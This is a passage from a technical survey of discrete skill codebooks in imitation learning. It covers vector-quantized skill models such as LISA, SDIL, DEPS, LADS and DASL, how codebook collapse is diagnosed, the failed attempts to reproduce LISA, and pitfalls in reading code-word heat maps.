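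The gradient is only a rough guide because it describes small movements around e_1, not what the skill policy would do on receiving e_2, so switching to e_2 could increase the error. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that these gradients are biased but that the method works anyway.

Two further terms keep the codebook and the outputs close together. The full loss is

L = −log p(x|e_k) + ‖sg[z̃] − e_k‖² + β‖z̃ − sg[e_k]‖²

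where x is the data to reproduce and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as fixed in that term. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second moves the codebook vector towards the selector's output. The third, called the commitment loss, moves the output towards the codebook vector, so that the outputs do not drift away faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results barely changed for values between 0.1 and 2. In the example, this pull towards (1, 0) delays the switch to code 2 from the fourth step to the fifth.

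A moving average can replace the second term. For each code, the model keeps a running count N_k and a running sum m_k of the outputs nearest to it. After each batch of training data, it updates them as follows:

N_k ← γN_k + (1 − γ)n_k

m_k ← γm_k + (1 − γ) Σ z̃

e_k = m_k / N_k

Here n_k is the number of outputs in the batch assigned to code k, and the sum runs over those outputs. Suppose γ is 0.99, N_1 is 2 and m_1 is (2, 0), and the outputs assigned to code 1 are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1). N_1 stays at 2, m_1 becomes (1.994, 0.004), and e_1 moves to (0.997, 0.002), which is 1% of the way to the mean of the two outputs. The update is a running version of k-means, a clustering algorithm that places each cluster's centre at the average of its members. A vector with no outputs assigned to it doesn't move, so its code can remain unused.

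The VQ-VAE, which is restricted to a codebook, modeled small photographs almost as well as a similar model with continuous variables (4.67 bits per dimension compared with 4.51, where lower is better). But it could use hundreds of codes for each photograph, whereas a skill library typically has one code active at a time, which conveys far less information.

### LISA

Work on learning codebooks of skills from demonstrations with written instructions began with LISA (Garg et al., 2022). According to the paper, earlier work on options had not used vector quantization. Later researchers still use LISA as a reference point, although some could not reproduce its results.

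LISA's selector is a small transformer, a type of network that processes sequences. It receives the observations so far and the instruction, which a pretrained language model has turned into vectors. It outputs a vector of 16 numbers, which the model replaces with the nearest of 20 codebook vectors, or 50 on the hardest navigation tasks. The model keeps this code for H = 10 steps. The skill policy, also a small transformer, receives the code and the states from at most the last H steps.

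The instruction affects the actions only through the codes, which can carry little detail. In LISA's robot-arm dataset, a recording lasts 20 steps, so the selector makes two choices. With 20 codes, there are 400 possible pairs, or about 8.6 bits. That is enough to distinguish a handful of tasks but not enough to specify an exact position on the table, so such details have to come from the observations.

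The training objective is

L = L_BC + λL_VQ, with L_VQ = ‖sg[q(z̃)] − z̃‖²

where L_BC is the behaviour-cloning loss, q(z̃) is the nearest codebook vector and λ is 0.25. L_VQ is the commitment loss, and the codebook itself follows the moving-average rule. Garg and colleagues argue that L_VQ also increases the mutual information between codes and instructions, so that LISA needs no separate language term.

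Training the selector and the skill policy together greatly improves performance. When the skill policy was instead trained on codes from k-means clustering of the combined instruction and state vectors, its success rate on the hardest navigation tasks was 20.2%, compared with 49.1% for LISA. K-means groups situations with similar vectors, but those situations may call for different actions. LISA can adjust its codes to fit the actions.

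### How well LISA performed

Garg and colleagues compared LISA with a flat transformer that had a similar number of parameters but no skills, and that received the instruction directly. They tested navigation in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent sees only the nearby squares and follows written instructions, such as to visit a box and a purple door before going to a grey one. The table gives success rates in percent on three sets of tasks, with LISA first and the flat transformer second.

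| BabyAI level | 1,000 demonstrations | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToSeq | 59.4 vs 49.3 | 65.4 vs 62.1 | 77.2 vs 74.1 |
| SynthSeq | 46.3 vs 42.3 | 53.3 vs 52.1 | 61.2 vs 64.2 |
| BossLevel | 49.1 vs 44.5 | 58.0 vs 60.1 | 69.8 vs 72.0 |

LISA's advantage is largest with little data. On the two harder levels it reverses as the data grow, though the BossLevel differences at 10,000 and 100,000 demonstrations are within the variation between training runs. One explanation is that the codebook encourages skill reuse, which helps when most instructions are new. With 1,000 demonstrations, about 76% of the GoToSeq test instructions did not appear in the training data, compared with 48% at 100,000. As the training data cover more combinations, a flat network has less need for a codebook, and the codebook starts to restrict the policy.

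The robot-arm tests used LOReL, a set of 50,000 short recordings of a simulated arm acting at random, which crowd workers later labelled with instructions. With camera images as input, LISA averaged 40% success on six familiar tasks and the flat transformer 15%, but results varied widely between tasks. The appendix to Garg and colleagues' paper reports that LISA closed the drawer in every run, compared with 10% for the flat transformer, but opened it in only 20%, compared with 60%. Neither system ever turned the tap to the left. Code 14, which goes with words about closing a drawer, therefore comes from the task that LISA had learned best and may not be typical of the library.

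LISA's advantage also depended on how people phrased the instructions. When the researchers replaced the noun with a synonym, LISA succeeded in 33.3% of runs and the flat transformer in 13.3%. When people rewrote the whole instruction in their own words, the two were almost level, at 27.4% and 27.0%.

To test whether LISA could combine its skills, Garg and colleagues wrote 15 new instructions, most of which joined two tasks, such as "shut drawer and turn faucet right". LISA succeeded in 20.89% of runs and the flat transformer in 13.33%. LISA's rate is about 1.6 times the transformer's, though the paper calls it nearly double. The paper's description implies 450 runs per system, which would mean 94 successes for LISA and 60 for the transformer. A planner that could use a reward function and a learned model of the environment succeeded in 18.18% of runs. LISA therefore combined skills more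 often than the alternatives, but it still failed in about four out of five runs.

Two of the 15 instructions, to move the white mug right and the black mug down, tested whether LISA had separate codes for colours and directions that it could recombine after training on other mug movements. The researchers hoped it would, but saw no sign of this. This suggests that LISA's codes are closer to whole tasks than to the individual words of an instruction.

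Task success is also a poor guide to the right number or length of skills. In single training runs on BossLevel, the success rate was 47% with either 20 or 50 codes and 43% with 100. It was 32% when the selector chose a new code at every step, 52% when it chose every 5 steps, and 47% when it chose every 10 or 50. BossLevel demonstrations average about 84 steps, so the selector makes only about two choices per episode with a horizon of 50, yet the agent did as well as with a horizon of 10, which allows eight or nine. The horizon, H, also sets how many past steps the skill policy receives, so the extra memory may have offset some of the effect of fewer choices.

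### Tying codes to recorded actions

LISA's codes must carry information about the instruction. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead ties each code to what the demonstrator did. Its method, SDIL, learns from a set of good demonstrations mixed with a set of unreliable ones, and aims to extract the useful parts of the latter.

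At every time step, SDIL's selector turns the current state and the last five state-action pairs into a vector and compares it with K prototypes, which serve the same purpose as codebook vectors. It does not always take the nearest. Each prototype gets a probability in inverse proportion to its distance d:

p(k) = (1/d_k) / Σ_j (1/d_j)

For the output (0.8, 0.3) in the earlier example, the distances are 0.36, 1.06 and 2.22, which gives probabilities of 66.6%, 22.6% and 10.8%. SDIL then draws a code using Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and picks the largest, with an approximation that lets gradients through. Unlike LISA, SDIL draws its code from probabilities, so an observer can see how likely each of the other codes was.

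SDIL's objective is L_imi + λL_mi, where L_imi is the imitation loss and L_mi rewards mutual information between the code and the state-action pair, I((s,a); z). An extra network estimates this information by learning to score matching pairs high and mismatched pairs low. Transitions count as matching if they fall in the same cluster and seem to be of similar quality.

This information has two parts:

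I((s,a); z) = I(s; z) + I(a; z|s)

The first part measures how much the code reveals about where the agent is, and the second measures how much it reveals about the action once the state is known. A model with one code per room would do well on the first part even if the code had no effect on how the agent moved. Zhao and colleagues' maps of a four-room grid world show skills that each belong to a particular region. The maps also show the kind of difference that the second part measures. In the same room, one skill heads for the room to the lower right, while another stays to reach a particular spot.

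SDIL also estimates how good each skill is. It computes (p_good − p_unreliable)/p_good, where p_good and p_unreliable are how often the skill's code occurs in good and unreliable demonstrations, and multiplies the result by how accurately the skill predicts actions. Before that multiplication, a skill used in 10% of good steps and 5% of unreliable ones scores 0.5, while one used in 10% and 20% scores −1. After this discovery phase, SDIL freezes the skills, trains a new selector on the good demonstrations alone, and then adjusts all the parts together. This last step can change what a code does, so the names and scores from the discovery phase may no longer fit the finished policy.

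In a key-and-door grid world, SDIL earned an average reward of 93.2 when trained on both good and unreliable demonstrations, compared with 81.8 for ordinary behaviour cloning and 87.1 for the best competing method. In the four-room world, the skill library made little difference with only good demonstrations: SDIL scored 28.2 and behaviour cloning 27.6. Using the unreliable demonstrations raised SDIL's score to 33.5 but lowered behaviour cloning's to 26.7. Without the mutual-information term (λ = 0), SDIL could not extract useful knowledge from the unreliable demonstrations, and its performance also fell when λ exceeded 2.

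Zhao and colleagues also tested SDIL on hospital records of patients with sepsis, counting a treatment history as good if the patient recovered. SDIL predicted 49.4% of the recorded treatments in these histories, compared with 45.1% for the best competing method. These percentages measure agreement with the doctors' choices, not whether following SDIL would help patients.

### A continuous variable beneath the skill

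A robot needs to grasp objects in many positions, and a single code for "grasp" does not specify which one. The skill policy can fill in this detail from the state, as in LISA and SDIL. Rao, Sadeghi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies*, instead put a continuous variable between the skill and the action. At each time step, their model, HeLMS, does the following:

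1. The selector picks a skill y, based on the previous skill and the current situation.
2. A network specific to that skill draws a continuous vector z, taking into account where the objects are.
3. A low-level controller turns z and the robot's own joint readings into an action.

The controller receives neither the skill's number nor the objects' positions, so both can affect the action only through z.

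Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded actions and applies two penalties. One keeps the sequence of skills close to a learned table of which skill tends to follow which. The other keeps z close to a standard normal distribution and has the form β_z KL(q(z|y,x) ‖ N(0, I)), where x is the situation and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For one dimension of z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

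½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The average of this value is an upper limit on how much z reveals about the situation beyond the choice of skill. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the value is 1.18 bits. Two such dimensions could carry up to 2.4 bits, about as much as a choice among five skills. Raising β_z reduces how much information z carries, so the behavior depends more on the skill itself.

Rao and colleagues trained HeLMS on recordings of another trained agent using a simulated arm to stack a red object on a blue one. In a version with five skills, holding one fixed made the arm lift, reach for the red object or close its gripper, depending on the skill. While training on the recordings, the selector also receives a few future time steps, which a working robot doesn't have, so the researchers trained a new selector by reinforcement learning for each new task. How often the original selector picks each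 skill therefore describes the recordings rather than the finished robot, as with DDO.

Both kinds of variable were useful. When the researchers set the variance of z to zero, the skills still sped up learning with simple objects, but the full model did much better with awkward shapes. HeLMS was also the only method to earn any reward when only a completed stack was rewarded. A purely continuous version matched HeLMS on one of the four unfamiliar sets of objects and beat it on another, where the robot often had to turn the bottom object before stacking. That movement was rare in the recordings, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the skills may have made the robot less flexible.

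### Skills with parameters

*Learning Parameterized Skills from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer design, DEPS, whose skills resemble functions in a computer program. A slicing skill might be slice_fruit(x, y, z), with x, y and z specifying where and how to cut. DEPS picks one of 10 skills, then four continuous parameters for it, and then an action.

To measure how easily a low-level network could do without skills, the researchers first trained a classifier to identify which of 90 simulated household tasks a robot was doing from a single observation. It was right 84% of the time on new recordings. A skill policy that receives such images could therefore often recognise the task and reproduce the actions it learned for it, whatever code it was given. Gupta and colleagues saw signs of this in an earlier version, which predicted the recorded actions about as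 well as a single network without skills.

DEPS therefore withholds almost everything from its action network. It gives the network no images and compresses the robot's own position readings, s_proj, into one number:

s′ = tanh(w · s_proj + b)

The weights w and b depend on the skill and its parameters. The number works like a position along a path. In the recordings Gupta and colleagues plotted, it rose or fell steadily while one skill was active and jumped when the skill changed. The skill and its parameters have to supply the rest of the information about what to do.

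After brief further training on ten unfamiliar tasks, DEPS averaged 34% success, compared with 15% for a flat behaviour-cloning network and 10% for PRISE, another skill-based method. Giving the action network two numbers instead of one cut DEPS's success to 13%. On long tasks that mostly combined familiar ones, DEPS had almost no advantage, at 8% compared with 7%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that compressing the state so severely may reduce precision.

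A version of DEPS with only discrete skills succeeded 6% of the time, and one with only continuous parameters succeeded 15% of the time, though the second result varied greatly between training runs. The 6% probably understates how well codes alone can work, because the action network in that version may still have received only one number about the robot's state, which would have left it unable to target a particular object. LISA's skill policy doesn't have this limitation because it receives camera images.

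The skill numbers in DEPS are less informative than they appear. The researchers stopped giving the skill number directly to the action network, because including it could make training unstable or leave the model using a single skill. They report that the parameters of different skills occupy separate ranges, so one can identify the active skill from the parameters alone. The instruction also influences the choice of parameters, which gives it a second way to affect the actions that it doesn't have in LISA. Although training assigns each skill one set of parameters per recording, the finished policy can change them at every step, so a robot could alter its movement considerably while the skill number stays the same.

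### Codes or continuous parameters

In direct comparisons, neither continuous skills nor codes were always better for control. In Garg and colleagues' tests, continuous skills did slightly better than codes on BossLevel (51% vs. 47%) but worse on LOReL with full state information (60.0% vs. 66.7%). Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their own system, where continuous skills were slightly ahead on GoToSeq (65.26% vs. 63.93%) and far behind on LOReL (31.95% vs. 54.51%). Codes may help more on LOReL because its recordings come from a randomly acting arm and show many different ways of doing the same task, which codes can keep separate. The gap on LOReL was about 7 points in one system and 23 in the other, so it also depends on the rest of the design.

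Continuous parameters have a clearer drawback for an observer, because a skill's name doesn't show which parameters the robot used. Suppose a robot has a skill called "grasp" whose parameters set the position of the gripper. A log of skill names would read "grasp" whether the robot picked up a knife by the handle or by the blade. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the parameters of their grasping skill shifted the grasp smoothly, which suggests that the name stays accurate over at least part of the range. To rely on the name, an observer would need to check the rest of the range and record the parameters along with the skill.

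The same problem arises when a system corrects its movements after choosing a code. *ARP* (2026) observes that turning continuous movements into codes inevitably loses precision, and adds a network that refines the resulting action in two steps. This makes fine movements more accurate, but the final action depends partly on a correction that is not in the list of skills.

*CoBoVLA* (2026) keeps the correction discrete with residual vector quantization, in which a second codebook encodes the error left by the first. In the earlier example, replacing (0.8, 0.3) with (1, 0) leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.3). If the second codebook contains (−0.2, 0.2), the sum is (0.8, 0.2), and the squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.01. *CoBoVLA* has 32 coarse codes and 32 correction codes, and chooses segment boundaries to minimize the bits needed to describe the codes, durations and remaining errors. The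 library is still finite, but it has 1,024 combinations, and a name for a coarse code covers 32 variants of the movement.

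## When codes go unused or lose their meaning

A model with a 20-entry codebook may learn fewer than 20 skills, because training can leave most of the entries unused or give them roles that have little to do with skills. Task success may not reveal the problem, because a skill policy that sees the state can sometimes complete the task without using the codes. A codebook can fail in at least four ways, and a model can pass the test for one while failing the test for another.

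### Four failures and how to detect them

In codebook collapse, the selector picks one code, or very few, almost all the time. A common way to detect this is usage perplexity, 2^H(z), where H(z) is the entropy in bits of the codes' overall frequencies. Perplexity measures the effective number of codes, from 1 when only one code is used to K when K codes are used equally often. If a model picks its four codes 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the time, H(z) is 0.24 bits and the perplexity is about 1.18, even though all four codes appear in the log. The frequencies have to be measured across many tasks, since a healthy model may need only one or two codes for any one of them.

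The selector can also use every code while the skill policy ignores them. The relevant quantity here is

I(a;z|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s,z),

the average amount that the code reveals about the action once the state is known. In the key-and-door example, where the robot moves left with probability 0.9 under "fetch" and 0.2 under "open", this is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 bits. In the variant where it moves left with probability 0.76 under either code, it is 0. Ordinary runs can give a misleading zero if the selector always picks the same code in a given state, because they never show what another code would have done. It is safer to feed the skill policy randomly chosen codes in the same state and measure how much its action changes.

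A model can do well on both measures if its codes merely relabel actions. Suppose the robot uses code 1 whenever it is about to move left and code 2 whenever it is about to move right. If it moves each way equally often, the perplexity is 2, and I(a;z|s) is as high as it can be because the code determines the action. But the codes may switch at every step, and they don't represent skills like fetching or opening. To catch this, an observer can measure how many steps pass before the code changes, and how well the code predicts the action without the state, since "fetch" should lead to different movements depending on where the key is.

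At the other extreme, each code can stand for a whole task. Kitchen, a simulated benchmark, has 22 training instructions, each listing four jobs such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. A model with 22 codes could use a separate code for each instruction and imitate the recordings well. But it would have no codes for single jobs, such as opening the microwave, to recombine when a new instruction listed the same jobs in a different order. Two signs of this are a code that never changes during an episode and tasks that share steps but no codes. For tasks with a single job, one code per task may be reasonable.

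Jiang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions*, warn that models that learn when to end a skill easily drift to one of these extremes. Fixing skill length in advance, as LISA does, prevents switching at every step but not collapse.

### LISA's argument about mutual information

Garg and colleagues base their claim that LISA needs no separate language term on the identity I(z;l) = H(z) − H(z|l), for codes z and instructions l. The commitment loss, which pulls the selector's output towards the nearest codebook vector, is supposed to reduce H(z|l) and so increase the mutual information. (The paper writes L_VQ = −H(z|l), which has the wrong sign for a loss that training minimises, but the intended claim is clear.)

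The gap in the argument is H(z). Suppose the selector outputs (1, 0) for every instruction and every state, and one of the codebook vectors is (1, 0). The commitment loss is then exactly zero, its minimum, even though the selector has collapsed to a single code. H(z|l) is also zero, but so is H(z), so the codes carry no information about the instructions.

The loss does not reliably reduce H(z|l) either, because it measures distance, not entropy. If, regardless of the instruction, the outputs land exactly on code 1 in half of the states and exactly on code 2 in the other half, the loss is again zero. H(z) and H(z|l) are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is still zero.

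Garg and colleagues anticipate the first problem and argue that H(z) needs no constraint of its own, because the codes must carry enough information to predict the right actions, which keeps them diverse. In a footnote, they report that an extra term to encourage a high H(z) brought no gains. Their argument is reasonable if the skill policy can't predict the actions without the code. It is weaker if recent observations already show which task is under way, since the action loss then does little to push the selector to use more codes. Even when more codes would help, a code that falls out of use early may not recover, because training doesn't update unused codebook vectors.

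Garg and colleagues' paper also plots the mutual information between codes and language, which rises during training for several codebook sizes and skill lengths. This is some evidence against complete collapse in those runs, which would have made the estimate zero. However, the runs used BabyAI's BossLevel, the grid world, not the robot arm. Also, according to the appendix, the estimate compares the codes with vectors that combine the instruction and the state, so codes that only tracked the agent's location could score well.

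The estimate also replaces the model's choice of a single code for each input with probabilities that depend on distance. Suppose half of the inputs land exactly on one codebook vector and half on another. The actual codes carry 1 bit about the inputs. The paper's formula gives 0.04 bits if the two vectors are 1 unit apart and 0.91 bits if they are 3 units apart. Part of the rise in the plot could therefore come from the vectors spreading out, without any change in which inputs receive which code.

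### Attempts to reproduce LISA

Three later groups ran LISA on LOReL, the simulated robot-arm tasks, using state observations (15 numbers describing the robot and the objects) instead of camera images. Garg and colleagues had reported a success rate of 66.7% on the six familiar instructions.

Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning*, got 6.7% with LISA's released software and found that the model divided the tasks between only two skill codes. Jiang and colleagues saw the same collapse. LISA reached 38.6% after they updated its vector-quantization component to the latest version, but they could not reproduce the published figure. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 12.78%, with a few codes, such as 1 and 7, accounting for most of the activity.

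The table gives success rates in percent on the familiar instructions with state observations. Each later group was also testing its own method.

| Study | LISA | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 66.7 | LISA |
| Ju and colleagues | 6.7 | 60.2 (LCSD) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 38.6 (updated code) | 68.3 (LADS) |
| Chen and colleagues | 12.8 | 62.2 (DASL) |

Differences in testing are unlikely to explain the 54-point gap between the first and last rows, because both groups trained three models and used the same six instructions. Chen and colleagues say they ran the official implementation, although they list training settings only for their own method. Researchers promoting a competing method have little reason to tune LISA carefully, but three groups found the same symptom, and changing only the quantization code made a large difference. This suggests that LISA's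 training is fragile or that the released code differs from the version behind the published result, but it does not show that LISA collapsed in the original experiments. None of the newer methods clearly beats the original 66.7%.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the collapsed LISA model still closed the drawer in 52% of attempts, with a spread of 41 points between training runs. It succeeded in 0% to 7% of attempts on each of the other five tasks.

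Their averages for LISA are inconsistent. The main table gives 11.08%, the mean over five ways of phrasing the instructions. The tables on components and computing requirements give 19.08%, exactly 8 points more, without explanation. The average for their own method also varies, from 53% to 58.49%. The gap between the two methods is about 40 points either way, so the overall comparison still holds, but small differences between variants deserve little weight.

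The comparison between state and image observations is less reliable because Chen and colleagues ran only the state version themselves and copied the image results from earlier publications. In the same main table, LISA averages 30.14% with images, which suggests that only state observations cause trouble. But when Ju and colleagues ran the released code with images, LISA succeeded just 10.3% of the time, compared with the 40% that Garg and colleagues had reported.

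### Re-initialised codes and reconstructed instructions

Ju and colleagues' method, Language Conditioned Skill Discovery (LCSD), closes the gap in LISA's argument by giving H(z) something to hold it up. It aims to maximise

I(**z**;l) + I(l;z|s) = H(l) − H(l|**z**) + H(z|s) − H(z|l,s),

where **z** is the sequence of codes over a whole recording. H(l) is fixed by the dataset. To reduce H(l|**z**), an extra network tries to reconstruct a vector representing the instruction from the sequence of codes, counting each run of the same code once. A collapsed selector would do badly at this, because one code would have to stand for every instruction. The commitment loss is meant to reduce H(z|l,s), as in LISA.

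For H(z|s), LCSD relies on re-initialising codes that the selector rarely picks. During the first 200 epochs (passes through the training data), it counts the selections M_k of each code and keeps the code with probability

min(1, K·M_k / Σ_j M_j).

In the earlier example of four codes, a code with a 1% share keeps its vector with probability 0.04. Otherwise, LCSD moves the vector to a recent output of the selector, favouring outputs close to the old position. The selector is then likely to pick the code again, because the vector lies near outputs it actually produces. This makes the codes active but does not make them meaningful. If the selector's outputs are all similar, re-initialisation could split them arbitrarily among several codes that do the same thing, which would raise the perplexity and leave I(a;z|s) near zero.

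Re-initialisation alone raised LISA's success on the familiar instructions from 6.7% to 43.4% with state observations and from 10.3% to 24.5% with images. Adding instruction reconstruction helped less consistently. Averaged over five ways of phrasing the instructions, a version with both additions and LISA's type of action network scored 27.8% with states, slightly below the 30.1% for re-initialisation alone, but with images it scored 30.2%, compared with 22.0%. Full LCSD, which replaces the action network with a diffusion policy, reached 40.8% with states and 35.8% with images. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. Part of LCSD's advantage over LISA therefore comes from the diffusion policy rather than the codebook.

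The results on CALVIN, another simulated robot arm, show even more clearly that a low success rate is not enough to diagnose collapse. Re-initialisation raised LISA's success rate only from 10.1% to 10.9%. A diffusion policy with no skill codes scored 37.5%, slightly more than LCSD's 35.6%. Chen and colleagues take LISA's 10.1% as a likely sign of collapse, but if unused codes had been the main problem, bringing them back into use should have helped more.

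### Learning the codes apart from the selector

Jiang and colleagues say the instability arises because LISA's selector both interprets the instruction and determines, through its outputs, where the codebook vectors go. If it interprets instructions badly early in training, the skill policy learns from poor codes and then sends back poor gradients.

Their method, LADS, gives the second job to a separate network, the trajectory encoder, which is needed only for training. For each stretch of H steps:

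1. The trajectory encoder reads the recorded states and actions in the stretch and picks the nearest code.
2. The skill policy receives that code and learns to reproduce the actions.
3. The selector, which sees only the instruction and what happened before the stretch, learns to predict the number of the code.

All the networks train at the same time, but the selector's errors don't change the codebook. Because the selector predicts a code's number instead of a vector, it can also give two codes high probability at once. For an instruction to open the drawer and turn the tap, either task might come first. A selector that output a single vector could produce one between the two tasks' codes and pick a code that suits neither. Replacing the probabilities with a single vector lowered success on familiar LOReL instructions with images from 52.5% to 43.7%.

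LADS can also align the codes with language by training the sequence of codes from a recording to be more similar to that recording's instruction than to instructions from other recordings. With LOReL images, removing this alignment term reduced success from 52.5% to 6.2%. The settings for LOReL with state observations give the term a weight of zero, so LADS reached its 68.3% there, compared with 38.6% for the updated LISA, without explicit alignment. In Kitchen, removing the term reduced the number of completed jobs only slightly, from 2.25 out of four to 2.15.

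LADS also has a different skill policy from LISA and, with LOReL states, uses stretches of 5 steps instead of 10, so its improvement over LISA does not measure the effect of separate learning alone. In Kitchen with images, however, the skill policy does not explain the improvement. When Jiang and colleagues gave LISA the skill policy from LADS, LISA completed 0.84 jobs per episode, down from 0.93 with its own, while LADS completed 1.61.

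When Jiang and colleagues tested LADS on LOReL with images, it used most of its 20 codes. Several codes often went with the same instruction. For example, codes 2, 3, 6 and 10 all went with opening the drawer. With codes 2, 6 and 10, the arm moved towards the drawer by different routes. With code 3, it moved the opposite way, which the researchers think is the pull after the gripper grasps the handle. If so, some codes describe parts of a task, and 20 active codes would not amount to 20 different skills in the everyday sense.

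### A slower selector and a diffusion loss

Chen and colleagues' method, DASL, goes back to training the selector, the codebook and the skill policy together. They attribute collapse to noise from individual movements reaching the selector. They try to reduce that noise by keeping each code in force for I steps, so that the selector learns from the combined error over those steps.

DASL also adds a second task during training. It takes the vectors that represent the observations and the active codes over a short window, τ_0, and mixes them with random noise ε:

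τ_n = √ᾱ_n τ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_n) ε,

where ᾱ_n sets how much of the original remains at noise level n. A network receives τ_n, n and the codes, and learns to predict ε. Knowing the code should help it work out what the window looked like before the noise, which is meant to tie each code to a distinct kind of trajectory. The robot doesn't run this network, so DASL makes about 14 decisions per second with LOReL states, compared with about 2 for a method that uses diffusion to plan. Nothing in the loss forbids a single code, however, so whether it prevents collapse is a question for the experiments.

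Chen and colleagues built up DASL from LISA in steps. The table gives average success rates in percent on LOReL.

| Version | States | Images |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 19.08 | 30.14 |
| With a new way of feeding the code to the skill policy | 28.34 | 32.26 |
| The same, with diffusion loss | 32.08 | 31.19 |
| The same, with slower selector but no diffusion loss | 38.26 | 38.00 |
| DASL, with both | 58.49 | 50.66 |

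With states, the two additions raise the success rate by about 4 and 10 points separately and 30 together. Replacing the diffusion loss with other networks of the same size gave success rates of 41.30% and 44.15%, so the extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues count 14 distinct skills among the finished model's 20 codes, but they do not report code usage for the intermediate versions. We therefore can't tell from the table which addition prevented the collapse, or whether the additions raise the success rate in some other way.

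The explanation based on a slower selector also fits LISA poorly, because DASL's selector is the faster of the two on LOReL. It chooses a new code every 2 steps, whereas LISA as published keeps each code for 10. Slowing DASL's selector further didn't help either. Average success with states was 37.05% when it chose at every step, 54.51% at every 2 steps, 33.18% at every 4 and 30.51% at every 8. The slowest version closed the drawer 86% of the time and turned the tap left 80%, but it never completed three of the other four tasks. Choosing at every step seems harmful, but beyond that the interval looks like a setting to tune for each dataset.

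Having few codes does not by itself make a policy fail. DASL averaged 47.53% on LOReL states with a codebook of only 5, compared with 34.80% with 40. LISA's collapsed models did much worse than the 5-code version of DASL, probably because their few active codes did not divide the tasks usefully.

DASL's results elsewhere are good but not always the best. It succeeded 48.05% of the time on CALVIN, compared with 35.60% for LCSD, and beat LISA by about 5 points on BabyAI's GoToSeq with 1,000 demonstrations. In Kitchen, on familiar instructions, it completed 1.66 of the four jobs with state observations, well behind LADS at 2.25, but was slightly ahead with images. On LOReL instructions that mostly combined several tasks, DASL scored 23.61% with state observations, almost the same as LADS at 23.11%, and led by 32.50% to 20.40% with images. On a real robot arm with five drawer and banana tasks,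 it succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 56% for LISA.

### Rotated gradients

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, blame collapse on the straight-through estimator, because it gives every output assigned to the same code the same push for a given gradient, wherever the output lies. STAR instead treats the codebook vector q as a rotated and rescaled copy of the output e,

q = (‖q‖/‖e‖) R e,

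where R is the rotation that turns e to point in the direction of q. It holds R and the scale fixed and passes the gradient back through them.

If the outputs (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3) are both assigned to the code (1, 0), and the gradient at the code is (0.5, −1), the straight-through estimator gives both outputs that same gradient. With the rotation, they get (0.96, −0.89) and (0.14, −1.30), so they move in different directions. Depending on the gradient, they may move closer together or far enough apart to need different codes. The rotation doesn't directly help an unused codebook vector, which stays unused until an output comes near it.

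Li and colleagues report that STAR improves on other methods by around 12% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on a real robot. STAR also uses several layers of codebooks, predicts the coarse code before the finer ones, and adds a continuous correction to the final movement, so the 12% does not measure the effect of the rotation alone.

STAR learns its codes from short sequences of actions alone, then freezes them and trains a selector that takes the images and the instruction as input. Heavy use of its codebook would therefore show that the robot makes many kinds of movement, but these may not serve different purposes. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) instead describes codes learned from the scene at the start and end of a skill. Each code represents a change relative to its original scene, and the paper notes that applying it elsewhere rarely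 reproduces the same skill. Such a codebook could have a high perplexity and a strong effect on the robot's actions even if the same code opened a drawer in one scene and pushed a cup in another.

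## What the selector's choices show

Code numbers mean nothing by themselves, even in a model that uses many of its codes. Researchers usually work out what a code stands for by counting how often the selector picks it for each instruction word, in each task or over time. These counts describe the selector, but people often read them as descriptions of the skills as well.

### Codes against words

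To name LISA's codes, Garg and colleagues ran the model on each test instruction, listed the codes the selector picked, and paired every word of the instruction with every code on the list. Counting these pairs gives a table with a row for each word and a column for each code. A heat map colours each cell by its value, and a word cloud shows one column, with the most common words largest.

Garg and colleagues' main text shows one heat map with 20 codes for LOReL, the simulated robot arm, and one with 100 codes for BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI tasks. LISA had only 50 codes in the BossLevel performance tests, so the second map seems to come from a different model. In the LOReL map, a few cells are bright and most are dark, which Garg and colleagues take as a sign that each skill corresponds to particular words.

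The LOReL map is clearer partly because of how people worded the tasks. Their instructions share few words, so a single word is often enough to identify the task. BabyAI's instructions reuse a small vocabulary, and several codes go with the same words.

### What normalisation hides

In both maps, Garg and colleagues divided each count by the total for its code, so every column adds up to 1 and the maps don't show how often the selector picked each code. Suppose it picks code A 3 times, always for "close drawer", and code B 30,000 times, 27,000 of them for "close drawer" and 3,000 for "open drawer". Code A's column would show 1 for "close drawer", and code B's would show 0.9 for "close drawer" and 0.1 for "open drawer".

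| Word | Code A, count | Code A, share | Code B, count | Code B, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 3 | 50% | 27,000 | 45% |
| drawer | 3 | 50% | 30,000 | 50% |
| open | 0 | 0% | 3,000 | 5% |

Code A has the sharper column, but it accounts for only one choice in 10,000. The selector chose it three times, which is too few to establish its meaning. If the selector used code A equally often for opening and closing, all three choices would still be for "close drawer" one time in eight.

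Small sample size could matter for LISA. The LOReL tests include 77 instructions, and a 20-step episode allows two choices. Running each instruction once would yield 154 choices, or an average of fewer than eight per code.

The appendix to Garg and colleagues' paper also has maps with raw counts and maps normalised by row, which divide each count by the total for its word. In the example, code A's share of "close" would be 0.01%, which makes its rarity obvious. But a code that the selector picks often, whatever the instruction, would look important for every word. The safest approach is to look at the raw counts alongside both normalised versions.

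The length of an instruction also affects how bright a column looks. A code used only for "close drawer" has two cells at 50%, so it stands out more than an equally specific code used only for "move black mug right", which has four cells at 25%.

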